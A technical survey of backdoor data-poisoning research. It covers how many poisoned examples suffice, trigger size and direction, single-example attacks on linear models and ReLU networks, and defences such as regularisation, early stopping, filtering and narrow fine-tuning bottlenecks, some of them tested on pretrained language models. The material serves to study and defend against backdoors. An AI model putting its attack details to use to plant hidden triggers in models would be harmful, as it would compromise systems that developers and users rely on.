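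The capacity is zero when the data fill a convex body, such as a solid ball, and every small ball inside it has some probability of containing data. A linear rule that differed from the true one would have a tilted boundary, so it would mislabel ordinary data in a wedge of the solid ball. The learner therefore has to follow the true rule. The VC dimension is just as high as before, so a backdoor needs a class that is not only flexible but more flexible than the data require.

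Even data that cover every possible input can leave spare capacity if the rules are flexible enough. Manoj and Blum consider inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rules that can switch label up to d times along that line. If the true rule switches s times, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because changing the label of a single point uses two switches. If d is ten and s is two, a learner could memorise four arbitrary points. An attack that used this capacity would be less realistic, since the trigger would have to turn every input into exactly the same number.

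### Limits on the weights

The linear backdoor above needs a large weight on the unused feature. If the trigger changes that feature only half as much, the weight has to be twice as large, and a learner that only minimises mistakes doesn't penalise large weights. Manoj and Blum also study a linear learner with a limit on its weights, and show that it can't fit the poisoned examples.

Let γ now be the largest margin that any linear rule achieves on the clean data, and suppose permitted triggers move an input by at most γ. The learner looks for a weight vector of length at most 1/γ that gives every example a score with the correct sign and absolute value at least 1. Such a vector exists for the clean data.

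Suppose some permitted weights also fit the poisoned training set. With enough clean and poisoned examples, the rule would work on most new inputs of both kinds. At least one spam email would then score −1 or lower without the trigger and +1 or higher with it, a rise of at least 2. But the trigger moves an input by at most γ, which changes its score by at most (1/γ) × γ = 1. So no permitted weights fit the poisoned set, and the developer can tell from the errors that remain after training that something is wrong.

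"Enough" here means on the order of (R²/γ² + log(1/δ)) / ε² examples of each kind, where R is the greatest length of an ordinary input. This count does not depend on the number of features. The argument works even with an ε of 0.4, so if R is five times γ and δ is 0.05, the count is about 175 times a constant. The theorem doesn't guarantee a warning when there is less poison, and it never shows which examples are poisoned. It also doesn't apply to triggers that move inputs further than the margin. In related experiments, Cinà and colleagues found that models with stronger penalties on complexity resisted backdoors better.

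### Filtering out poison and learning in spite of it

A learner that knows which triggers are permitted can get a similar warning without being linear. It can use adversarial training, which counts a training example as a mistake if any permitted trigger would make the rule misclassify it, and minimises these mistakes. The filter must then block spam with the attacker's mark to avoid mistakes on clean spam, but let such spam through to avoid mistakes on the poisoned emails, and no rule can do both.

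Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, a developer can use the training error as a test. A low error means that the classifier resists every permitted trigger, and a high error is a reason to reject the dataset. In their experiment on MNIST digits, where the poisoned images had an X-shaped mark in the corner, the training error rose with the fraction of poisoned images.

They also prove that removing poison and learning a resistant classifier are nearly the same problem. In one direction, if a program can delete enough of the poison while keeping almost all the clean examples, adversarial training on the remaining data gives a resistant classifier. The result holds for poison fractions of up to a third.

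In the other direction, a method that learns a resistant classifier from poisoned data can be used to filter out the poison. A developer can split the training set in half at random, use the method to train a classifier on each half, and have each classifier label the other half. The trigger does not change a resistant classifier's predictions, so they differ from the false labels on most poisoned examples. Deleting every example whose label differs from the prediction therefore removes nearly all the poison and few clean examples. The learning method must tolerate twice the poison fraction that the filter handles, partly because one half may receive more than its share of the poison, so the two problems are only nearly equivalent.

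These results depend on knowing the permitted triggers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no method can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, and the resulting classifier tended to label any picture with a hat as a cat. Tennis balls had a similar effect without any tampering, because the ordinary training pictures already linked them to one class. Since ordinary photographs contain hats and tennis balls, the fixed-count theorem doesn't cover triggers like these either.

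### How far the result reaches

The theorem's count is an upper bound on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. Manoj and Blum write it with Ω, which usually marks a lower bound, so it is easy to misread. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, restate it as the number "required", but also prove that one specially built example can be enough for a linear classifier.

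For deep networks the bound is far too high to be useful. Bartlett and colleagues prove that for the most common type of network, the VC dimension grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of parameters. If we ignore constants, a network with a million parameters and ten layers has a VC dimension of about 140 million. At ε = 0.05 the bound is then almost 3 billion poisoned examples, while Tsipras and colleagues needed only 75 poisoned images. Manoj and Blum note that VC arguments do not explain how neural networks generalise to new data.

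The assumption of zero training mistakes matters even more, because the independence from clean data depends on it. Among a billion clean examples, a rule that got all 2,080 poisoned ones wrong would still be right on 99.9998% of the training set. A learner that needs only 99.999% training accuracy could therefore reach it without fitting any of the poisoned examples. Peinemann and colleagues compare two other general bounds, both of which weaken in proportion to the size of the training set when the poison count stays fixed. One is roughly the training loss divided by the poison fraction. If a learner fits every example perfectly, the loss is exactly zero and the fraction no longer matters.

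Real training also differs from the theorem in a way that helps the attacker. The theorem's count must be enough even for the perfectly fitting classifier in the class that is worst for the attacker, whereas networks in practice learn some patterns much sooner than others. A fixed trigger may be one of the patterns learned early, since Tsipras and colleagues found that their networks often had a lower loss on poisoned images than on ordinary ones.

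The definition of capacity is also all-or-nothing. Even a tiny amount of variation in the data along a direction counts as filling that direction. This can reduce the capacity to zero, although a trigger along that direction might still work very well with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Peinemann and colleagues describe a result by Wang and colleagues that takes the amount of variation into account. For normally distributed data, the most successful trigger lies in the direction where the data vary least.

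Other theoretical work suggests that a learner can make a fixed number of poisoned examples harmless by not trying to fit them all. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who wants one particular test input misclassified and can replace a given fraction of the training set. The best possible learner keeps its error rate to the order of the VC dimension times that fraction. It trains many classifiers on different parts of the data and lets them vote, so a few poisoned examples can influence only a few votes. For the 100-feature classifier, 2,080 poisoned examples would give an error bound of about 21% in a dataset of a million and about 0.02% in a billion, ignoring constants. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) cites a similar earlier result by Gao and colleagues that any learnable class remains learnable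 if the poison fraction shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

These results concern ordinary test inputs, and a triggered input is by definition not ordinary, so the results do not contradict Manoj and Blum. But the reasoning about votes applies to any test input. If most of the classifiers were trained without poisoned examples, they can't have learned the trigger from the poison. They might still misclassify a triggered input by accident, since nothing in the clean data shows how to classify it.

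*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) also uses the VC dimension, but in a setting where the attacker alters the model directly instead of poisoning its data. The trigger is a single input drawn at random from ordinary data, and the defender must decide whether a given input is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the best defender's error rate is of the order of the VC dimension times the share of inputs on which the altered model differs from the original. For a VC dimension of 101 and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, the error rate is about one in 10,000, times a constant. The defender can detect such a narrow backdoor because the altered model still answers almost all other inputs correctly, and the defender can use those answers to predict the original model's output on the trigger. The method relies on the trigger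 resembling ordinary data, so it doesn't work for the triggers in Manoj and Blum's theorem, about which ordinary data provide no information.

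## Backdoor learning curves: model complexity and the speed of learning a trigger

Memorisation capacity determines whether any rule can fit both the clean and the poisoned data, but not how easily training finds one. Cinà and colleagues (journal version 2024) studied how easily models learn a backdoor by using backdoor learning curves, which track the loss on triggered inputs as poisoned examples are given more weight in training. How fast the loss falls depends partly on the model's complexity, which its developer can control.

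### From the training objective to a slope

In symbols, training finds the parameters w*(β) that minimise

L(clean training data, w) + β · L(poisoned training data, w) + λ · Ω(w)

Here L is the loss, and β, the weight of the poison, runs from 0 to 1. Ω(w) is the penalty on complexity, such as the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets its strength. Adding this penalty is a form of regularisation.

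The backdoor learning slope is the steepness of the backdoor learning curve at β = 0. By the chain rule, it is the product of two factors:

slope = ∇L_test · dw*/dβ

The first factor, the gradient ∇L_test, gives the change in the loss on triggered test inputs when each parameter changes slightly. The second is the rate at which the best parameters move as the poison gains weight. There is usually no formula for w*, but the gradient of the training objective must be zero at its minimum:

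∇L_clean(w*) + β∇L_poison(w*) + λ∇Ω(w*) = 0

This holds for every β, so the derivative of the left side with respect to β is also zero. Since β appears directly in the second term and indirectly through w*, differentiating gives

∇L_poison(w*) + H · dw*/dβ = 0

where H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the objective curves in each direction. Solving for dw*/dβ and substituting it into the first equation gives

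slope = −∇L_test · H⁻¹ · ∇L_poison

At β = 0, every term on the right comes from the model trained on clean data, so a developer can compare many training settings without retraining on poisoned data for each one.

The formula is closely related to influence functions, which estimate how a model's loss on one test input would change if one training example counted slightly more. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) gives the same expression for a single training example and a single test input. Adding up the influence of every poisoned example on every triggered test input gives the backdoor learning slope.

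Raw slopes can be any size, so Cinà and colleagues rescale them:

θ = −(2/π) · arctan(slope)

The result lies between −1 and 1. A value near 0 means that the poison barely changes the loss on triggered inputs, and a value near 1 means that the loss falls very steeply.

### A worked example with one weight

Suppose a spam filter is already trained, and the only parameter that can still change is u, the weight on the attacker's mark. The filter starts with u = 0 and gives marked spam a 10% probability of being legitimate. Clean mail never contains the mark, so only the penalty, λu², limits u, and the curvature H is 2λ.

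With the usual logarithmic loss, each poisoned email contributes a gradient of −0.9, the gap between the filter's 10% estimate and the false label. If there are m poisoned emails, u initially grows at a rate of 0.9m/(2λ) as β increases. The average loss on new marked spam therefore has a slope of −0.9 × 0.9m/(2λ), or about −0.4m/λ. For 100 poisoned emails and λ = 10, the slope is about −4 and θ is 0.85. Doubling the number of poisoned emails doubles the slope but raises θ only to 0.92, because the rescaling compresses large values.

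Solving for the fully poisoned filter, with β = 1 and λ = 10, gives these results:

| Poisoned emails | Estimated probability that marked spam is legitimate | Loss on marked spam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.30 |
| 50 | 36% | 1.03 |
| 100 | 53% | 0.63 |
| 200 | 70% | 0.36 |
| 400 | 82% | 0.20 |

The first 50 poisoned emails reduce the loss by 1.27, and the last 200 reduce it by only 0.16. As the filter learns the mark, each poisoned email has less effect on u, and the penalty limits further growth in u more strongly.

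In this example only the ratio m/λ matters, so if the penalty is ten times as strong, the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned emails. The number of clean emails has no effect, because the objective sums the loss over all examples. If the developer instead averages the loss over n training emails and keeps λ fixed, m/n replaces m, and the result depends on the poison fraction. So whether more clean data helps can depend on whether the developer strengthens the penalty as the dataset grows.

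### Poison fraction, trigger size and regularisation

Cinà and colleagues first tested simple classifiers on pairs of classes: the digits 7 and 1 from MNIST, airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, and fish and trucks from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. Each task had 1,500 training images and 500 test images. The poison fractions were 1%, 10% and 20%, or about 15, 150 and 300 images. Two other pairs from each dataset gave similar results.

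Three of the classifiers were linear: logistic regression, a ridge classifier and a linear support vector machine. The fourth was a kernel classifier, which compares each input with training examples and can draw a curved boundary between the classes. Its parameter γ controls how intricate that boundary can be. For the photographs, all four classifiers used features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels.

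The triggers came in two strengths. On the digits, the trigger was a patch of 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 pixels, and on CIFAR-10, 8 × 8 or 16 × 16. On Imagenette, it was a pattern spread over the image, either almost invisible or much more visible. The attack swapped the two labels, and a linear classifier can't learn to do that with a single patch, because the patch always shifts the classifier's score in the same direction. Each class therefore had its own trigger.

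The loss on triggered images fell faster with more poison, a larger or more visible trigger, or weaker regularisation. Flexible classifiers learned the backdoor quickly even at 1% poison, with little change in their loss on clean images, while strongly regularised ones learned it slowly. Reducing γ in the kernel classifier also slowed backdoor learning.

The linear classifiers' weights generally grew as they learned the backdoor, which helps explain why a penalty on large weights hinders that learning. Trigger size matters for the same reason. If a patch has to change the score by a fixed amount, spreading that change over 36 pixels instead of 9 reduces the required sum of squared weights to a quarter. The kernel classifier didn't always need larger weights, because with a high γ and weak regularisation it was already flexible enough to fit the poisoned examples.

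In some settings, the classifier was flexible enough to learn the ordinary task but not the backdoor as well, so clean accuracy was high and attack success was low. There were fewer such settings when the trigger was stronger. Cinà and colleagues recommend regularising as much as possible while keeping accuracy acceptable. However, their tasks were easy and had only two classes, and a harder task may not tolerate as much regularisation.

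One sentence in the paper seems to contradict that advice. Both the 2022 preprint by Cinà and colleagues and the journal version describe the safe region for linear classifiers as "low-regularized classifiers", which is probably a slip for "highly regularised". The next sentence says that strong regularisation and a small γ "also" constrain the kernel classifier, which makes sense only if the safe linear classifiers are constrained too. The paper's remarks and conclusion favour strong regularisation as well. The slope formula supports this, since a larger λ increases the curvature H and flattens the slope.

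They also used influence functions to find the seven training images that most affected the classification of a randomly chosen test image. Many of the seven contained the trigger when the classifier was complex, but not when it was simple. These are individual examples, but they fit the other results.

### Deep networks at two poison fractions

For deep networks, Cinà and colleagues used ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, both already trained on other images. They fine-tuned both networks on all ten Imagenette classes for 10 or 50 epochs (passes through the training data), with either 5% or 15% of the data poisoned.

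| Network | Epochs | Attack success at 5% poison | Attack success at 15% poison | Clean accuracy at 5% | Clean accuracy at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 42% | 88% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 53% | 89% | 97.4% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72% | 94% | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 81% | 95% | 98.8% | 98.9% |

Raising the poison from 5% to 15% increased attack success by 46 percentage points for ResNet-18 trained for 10 epochs (the first row) and by 14 for ResNet-50 trained for 50 epochs (the last row). Assuming that success was near zero without poison, returns diminished on average in every row. Each percentage point of poison added about 8 points of success up to 5% and about 5 points after that for ResNet-18, compared with about 16 and 1.4 for ResNet-50.

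Much of the difference between the rows arises because the success rate cannot exceed 100%. Tripling the poison reduced the failure rate from 58% to 12% in the first row and from 19% to 5% in the last. In all four rows, the failure rate fell to between a fifth and a quarter of its original value. By this measure, the extra poison was about as effective for the larger network as for the smaller one.

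Two poison fractions can't determine the shape of the curve. The first row is compatible with a steady rise from 42% to 88%, or with a jump to 88% at 6% poison followed by a plateau. The backdoor might also have had no effect until 4% poison, or worked a third of the time at 1%. Locating a threshold or the start of a plateau would require testing several more fractions, preferably with repeated runs, since the table gives a single value for each setting.

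The table does show how much the model matters. At 5% poison, replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 added about 30 points, and training for 50 epochs instead of 10 added about 10. At 15% poison, the larger network added about 6 points and the longer training only about 1. Comparing the two networks only at 15% would therefore understate the effect of network size.

### Why the slope fails for deep networks

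The derivation of the slope assumes that the best parameters move smoothly as β increases and that H has an inverse. These assumptions work well for the simple classifiers, whose objectives are convex, or bowl-shaped, but a deep network's objective has many minima and can be flat in some directions.

Basu and colleagues tested how well influence functions predict the effect of retraining. On a tiny network that classified iris flowers, the rank correlation between predicted and actual influence was 0.97 with a penalty on the weights and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the predictions worse. The estimates are therefore least reliable for large, weakly regularised networks, which Cinà and colleagues found most vulnerable to backdoors. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano,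 Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined earlier experiments like these and wrote that the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

Cinà and colleagues avoided the formula for their ResNets. They trained each network with the poison at a small weight h and measured the change in loss directly:

slope ≈ (loss at β = h − loss at β = 0) / h

At the smallest step, h = 0.01, the rescaled slope was between 0.9955 and 0.9992 for every network, although attack success ranged from 42% to 95%. For ResNet-18 trained for 10 epochs, the slope was 0.9955 at both poison fractions, even though attack success more than doubled between them.

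The rescaling hides some real differences. The raw slopes are about −141 and −796 at the two extremes, so the loss on triggered images had already fallen by 1.4 to 8 when the poison had a hundredth of its normal weight. These differences vary mostly with the length of training, not the poison fraction.

A larger step doesn't solve the problem. At h = 1, where the measure reflects the total fall in loss between the clean and the fully poisoned network, it was 0.938 for a network with 81% attack success and 0.923 for one with 94%. One likely reason is that longer training makes a clean network more confident in the true class, so its loss on the attacker's label starts higher and can fall further. The slope shows that all these networks respond to the poison very early, but it can't replace measuring attack success.

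### Regularisation in larger tests

In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) tested whether ordinary training settings can make deep networks harder to backdoor. They searched over batch size, learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), random label changes and other settings, looking for combinations with high clean accuracy and low attack success. They then measured the poison fraction at which attack success reached about half its maximum. Their trigger covered 5% of each input, which makes it easier to learn than most realistic triggers.

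The table converts their fractions into approximate numbers of poisoned examples. The first four datasets contain images, and RTE contains pairs of short texts.

| Dataset | Training examples | Poisoned examples needed, ordinary settings | Poisoned examples needed, resistant settings | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3 | 16 | 89.3% → 86.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 21 | 72 | 92.7% → 90.5% |
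| CelebA (smiling or not) | 162,770 | 50 | 197 | 92.8% → 91.4% |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 51 | 128 | 57.9% → 54.6% |
| RTE | 2,490 | 10 | 39 | 70.2% → 68.9% |

The resistant settings multiplied the required poison by 2.5 to 5.3 and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. With four more realistic attacks on CIFAR-10, the factor was between 2.7 and 3.7. Under ordinary settings, the required fraction of poisoned examples varied a hundredfold between datasets, from 0.004% to 0.4%, while the required number varied only seventeenfold. This suggests that the number is the more stable measure, but the evidence is weak because the tasks and networks also differed.

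On CIFAR-10, settings that raised the required poison about ninefold lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. Settings that raised it about a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42 points, leaving a classifier that was wrong more than half the time. The resistant settings also did more harm to rare classes. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced the number of cat pictures to 500, these settings lowered accuracy on cats, perhaps because a model that learns little from a few poisoned examples also learns little from a few legitimate ones.

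Weight decay, the setting closest to the penalty in Cinà and colleagues' work, accounted for only about 1% of the variation in attack success on CIFAR-10, compared with 5% to 7% each for momentum, label changes, batch size, learning rate and the choice of optimiser. The search covered only weak weight decay, up to 0.001, so stronger penalties might have a larger effect. Still, the result suggests that advice based on linear classifiers may not apply directly to deep networks.

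### When shorter training helps

Stopping early protects a model only if it learns the ordinary task before the backdoor. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found the opposite order in image networks trained from scratch. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, and in every case the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It fell even faster when they poisoned more of the data. Stopping early would therefore produce a network that had learned the trigger but not the task. Some defences use the difference in how fast the loss falls to identify suspicious examples, as *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) explains.

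Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, found that a language model being fine-tuned usually learned its task before the backdoor trigger. In one test, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger was an added sentence. Training for 1 epoch instead of 10 cut attack success from almost 100% to 35%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.9% to 90.8%. With two epochs, attack success was still 87%.

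Limiting the model's capacity could work better. Zhu and colleagues froze the original parameters and trained a small add-on that adjusted the model only through a narrow bottleneck. When the trigger was meaningless words, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 dimensions to 4 reduced attack success from 97% to 8% and clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Attack success was still 98% at 4 dimensions when the trigger was an added sentence, and 42% at one dimension.

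Pretraining probably explains why Zhu and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that models learned the ordinary task and the trigger in different orders. A pretrained model already has features useful for the ordinary task, so it can learn that task quickly, while a network trained from scratch has to develop them. Zhu and colleagues also found that a pretrained image network learned the ordinary task before a patch trigger if the learning rate was low, but neither a low learning rate nor shorter training stopped it from learning a trigger blended over the whole image. Cinà and colleagues also used pretrained ResNets and a trigger spread over the image. Reducing training from 50 epochs to 10 lowered attack success by at most 11 points.

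Zhu and colleagues also tested whether more poisoned data could overcome the narrowest bottleneck. When the trigger was a meaningless word, raising the poisoned fraction from 2.5% to 12.5% increased attack success only from 10% to 14%. When the trigger was a change in sentence structure, raising the fraction from 10% to 20% increased attack success from 42% to 66%, with no sign of a plateau.

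## A single poisoned example: the proof and its price

Stronger regularisation raises the number of poisoned examples an attack needs, but the experiments above don't show how low that number can go. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) left open the question of when a backdoor can succeed as the poison fraction shrinks to zero. Manoj and Blum had already given one answer, a fixed number of poisoned examples that is larger for model classes with a higher VC dimension. Peinemann and colleagues have since proved that one poisoned example is enough for linear models and some neural networks. However, their guarantee may require that example to be enormous, and the required size grows with the amount of clean data.

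### Why general bounds fail for one example

Wang and colleagues study a learner that estimates how likely an input is to have one of two labels. The attacker picks a random fraction ρ of the training examples, adds the same trigger to each and gives them all the target label. The learner's error on an input is the gap between its estimate and the best possible one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the trigger is long enough compared with the distance between the two classes, then

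error on clean inputs ≤ (E + h) / (1 − ρ)

error on triggered inputs ≤ (E + h) / ρ

Here E is the average error on new data with the same mixture of clean and poisoned examples. h is the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured in the trigger's direction. A large h means that clean and triggered inputs overlap.

The division by ρ comes from averaging. If poison makes up 10% of the data and the average error is 0.01, the error on triggered inputs can be at most 0.1, because 10% of 0.1 accounts for the whole average. If poison makes up 0.1%, the same calculation gives a limit of 10, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1.

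With one poisoned example among n, ρ is 1/n and the bound is at least n × E. More data reduce E, but usually too slowly to offset the factor of n. For flexible methods, Wang and colleagues give a common rate of n^(−2/(p+2)), where p is the number of features. With ten features, E shrinks as n^(−1/6), so n × E grows as n^(5/6) and the bound gets worse as the dataset grows. This doesn't show that the attack fails, and neither does their lower bound on the triggered error, which is close to zero or negative for a large trigger.

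Wang and colleagues conjectured that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the clean data and the learning algorithm. One of their examples is the nearest-neighbour method, which labels an input by a vote among the k most similar training examples. If k is 1, a single poisoned example can decide the label of every input near it. If k is 15 and the other neighbours all have the true label, the attacker needs eight.

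### The size and direction of the trigger

The bounds are more informative for a fixed poison fraction. The term h shrinks as the trigger gets longer or points in a direction in which the clean data vary less, so the best trigger direction for normally distributed data is the one with the lowest variance.

Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the dataset grows, the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs shrink at least as fast as an unpoisoned model's error on clean inputs. More data make this standard stricter, so the trigger has to grow, but only in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the number of examples. Going from 1,000 examples to a million lengthens it by about 41%. If the clean data don't vary in some direction, a trigger of any length works there. Peinemann and colleagues object that this definition of success ignores constant factors, so an attack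 can count as successful even if its error on triggered inputs is many times the clean error.

In a simulation with two features and 20% poison, longer triggers worked better, and the best direction was the one with the lowest variance. That direction was also perpendicular to the line between the two classes, so the simulation can't show which property mattered. On CIFAR-10, raising the brightness of a corner patch from 15 to 30 out of 255 increased attack success from 87% to 99%.

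A larger trigger isn't always better if the attacker can enlarge it only in training. A sticker on a real stop sign, for example, can only be so big. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, therefore kept the test trigger fixed and varied the strength α of the training trigger. For a linear model with squared loss and a typical trigger direction, they proved that the weight the model gives to that direction is proportional to

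α / (a + bα²)

where a and b are positive constants. The weight rises at first, peaks and then falls. A very strong training trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to fit that a small weight is enough, and a weaker test trigger then has little effect. A ResNet-18 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% poison showed the same peak in attack success. Flynn and colleagues also confirmed that triggers work best in the direction of lowest variance.

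### What the attacker must know

Earlier proofs that one example can be enough assumed an attacker who knows all the other training data. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) showed that such an attacker can make a linear or logistic regression learn any weights the attacker chooses. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. The attacker therefore adds up the gradients of the clean examples at the chosen weights and supplies one example whose gradient cancels the total.

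Peinemann and colleagues call their more general conjecture the one-poison hypothesis. It holds that an attacker with limited knowledge can backdoor any machine-learning model with one example, without much harm to its ordinary performance. They have proved it only for particular kinds of model. For a linear classifier, the attacker must know:

- the type of model and the learning algorithm, including the regularisation setting C
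- n, the number of clean training examples
- R, a length that no clean example exceeds
- B, a limit on the size of the model's scores

The attacker doesn't need to see any individual training example. In the first version of the proof, from 2025, the attacker had to know the mean and variance of the clean data's total size along the direction of attack. In the 2026 revision, the attacker chooses the direction at random and no longer needs to know these values.

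### Why nothing outweighs a long enough example

A linear classifier assigns the target label when an input's score, the weighted sum of its features, is positive. Training minimises

½ × (sum of squared weights) + C × (total hinge loss)

An example's hinge loss is zero if its score has the correct sign and is at least 1 in size. Otherwise, the loss equals how far the score is from meeting both conditions. A larger C means weaker regularisation, the opposite of λ in Cinà and colleagues' objective.

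The attacker draws a random direction and adds one example of length r in that direction, with the target label. As an image, this example would look like static, not like a clean example with a trigger added.

If the data have many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given clean example. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. With d features, the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. Let τ be a limit such that, with high probability, the cosines for all n clean examples are at most τ in size. With 1,000 clean examples and roughly 1,650 features, τ = 0.1 works with about 95% probability.

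Now suppose that training ended with the poisoned example's score still below 1. Shifting the weights slightly towards the poisoned example would reduce its loss at a rate of C × r². The same shift could increase the loss on clean examples at a rate of at most C × nτRr, because each of them overlaps so little with the poisoned direction. It could increase the penalty on the weights at a rate of at most 1. If the reduction is larger than both increases together, the shift improves the objective, so training had not reached its minimum after all. The trained classifier must therefore give the poisoned example a score of at least 1 whenever C × r² > 1 + C × nτRr, or

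r > ½ × ( nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C) )

The poisoned example's pull grows with the square of its length, while the opposing pull from the clean data grows only in proportion to the length, so a long enough poisoned example always outweighs the clean data.

To use the backdoor, the attacker adds B copies of the poisoned example to an input, which raises its score by at least B. No clean input scores below −B, so the new score is never negative.

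### The cost in length

With n = 1,000, τ = 0.1, R = 1 and C = 1, the condition is

r > ½ × ( 100 + √(10,000 + 4) ) ≈ 100

so the poisoned example must be about 100 times longer than any clean one. The table gives the length for other values, with R and C still equal to 1.

| Clean examples | Limit on the cosine (τ) | Length that guarantees the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
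| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10.1 |
| Any number | 0 | 1 |

Ten times as much clean data requires a poisoned example slightly more than ten times as long. The extra length is needed because a larger dataset is more likely to contain an example near the random direction. With 1,650 features, a million clean examples would raise τ to about 0.13 and the required length to about 134,000.

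The poison count can stay at one because the attacker uses a stronger trigger instead. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, call this kind of trade-off between trigger strength and poison fraction a budget curve. Peinemann and colleagues also cite a result by Xian and colleagues, for a different learning method, in which a strong trigger makes up for a small poison fraction. In the one-example proof, more features help the attacker because they make a random direction overlap less with the clean data, whereas in Manoj and Blum's theorem they raise the number of poisoned examples that is sufficient.

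The last row of the table describes a direction that the clean data don't use, such as a pixel that is always black. Only the penalty on the weights counteracts the poisoned example there, so a length just above 1/√C is enough for any amount of clean data. But the attacker has to know such a direction, and many datasets may not have one.

Images can't have the larger lengths in the table, because pixel values have a maximum. Hoang points out that limiting the size of inputs also blocks the attack that cancels the clean examples' total pull. Hoang's second theorem covers training methods that cap each example's pull on the weights. It shows that, for data spread evenly in all directions, 13/√D poisoned examples per clean example are enough, where D is the number of parameters. With about 1.7 million parameters, that is one poisoned example for every 100 clean ones. The sufficient number is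 again a fixed fraction of the data, although an attack might succeed with fewer poisoned examples.

A long poisoned example should reduce clean accuracy only slightly. If the example has length 100, a weight of 0.01 in the poisoned direction gives it a score of 1. A clean input of length 1 extends at most 0.1 in that direction, so this weight changes its score by at most 0.001. Peinemann and colleagues prove that if the clean data don't extend in that direction at all, the poisoned classifier treats clean inputs exactly as an unpoisoned one would.

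For other directions, the proof uses an adapted form of the clean-error bound of Wang and colleagues, which still holds for one poisoned example because dividing by 1 − 1/n changes almost nothing. The guarantee is weak because it only limits the error on clean data to about the error on a mixture that is almost entirely clean.

### Regression and neural networks

Linear regression predicts a number instead of a label, and the attacker wants triggered inputs to produce the number B. With squared error, the poisoned example's influence on the model shrinks as its prediction approaches B, so the example has to be longer. If B is 1 and the attacker accepts a shortfall of 0.1 on the poisoned example, the required length in the worked case rises from 100 to about 2,000. The attacker must also adjust the trigger for each test input to produce exactly B, which requires querying the trained model.

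The result for neural networks covers ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It also assumes that the network has no bias terms (constants that a unit adds to its input) and that its layers are wide enough for the variety of the data. The weights must start at random values and change only slightly during training. Peinemann and colleagues therefore describe their results as most relevant to very wide networks.

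Nearly perpendicular inputs don't stay nearly perpendicular inside such a network. By the formula in the proof, two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of about 0.32 after one random ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The clean data therefore counteract the poisoned example much more strongly than in a linear model. A long enough poisoned example still outweighs them, and the length in the theorem again grows in proportion to n.

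The trigger works because scaling the input to a network without bias terms scales the output by the same factor. If the attacker adds a very large multiple of the poisoned example to an input, the result is almost a scaled-up copy of the poisoned example, and the original content changes it only slightly. To know how large the multiple must be, the attacker needs an upper bound on how quickly the output changes near the poisoned example.

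### Shorter examples in practice

Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on five classification datasets and two regression datasets, using linear models and ReLU networks with three or five hidden layers. In classification, a single poisoned example made the models give the attacker's label to every triggered test input. Performance on clean data changed little, though it dropped modestly in some cases. In regression, attackers who couldn't query the model matched the target number less precisely.

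The poisoned examples could be far shorter than the theorems require. On CIFAR-10, a spam dataset and voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one. The trigger was also no longer than the longest clean example on the spam dataset, but it was about four times longer on CIFAR-10. For a linear classifier with as many examples and features as CIFAR-10, the theorem would require a poisoned example more than 4,000 times longer than any clean one.

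Much of this gap probably comes from the proof's worst-case assumption that every clean example opposes the poisoned one as strongly as τ allows. But some clean examples pull in the same direction as the poisoned one, most overlap with it less than the limit, and those the classifier already gets right by a comfortable margin don't pull at all. In the worked case with 1,650 features, the typical length needed would be about 1.5 if the clean examples pulled in unrelated directions, so that the opposing pull grew with √n, and about 25 if they all pulled the same way, so that it grew with n. The experiments used only one training-set size per dataset, so they can't show which growth rate is more accurate.

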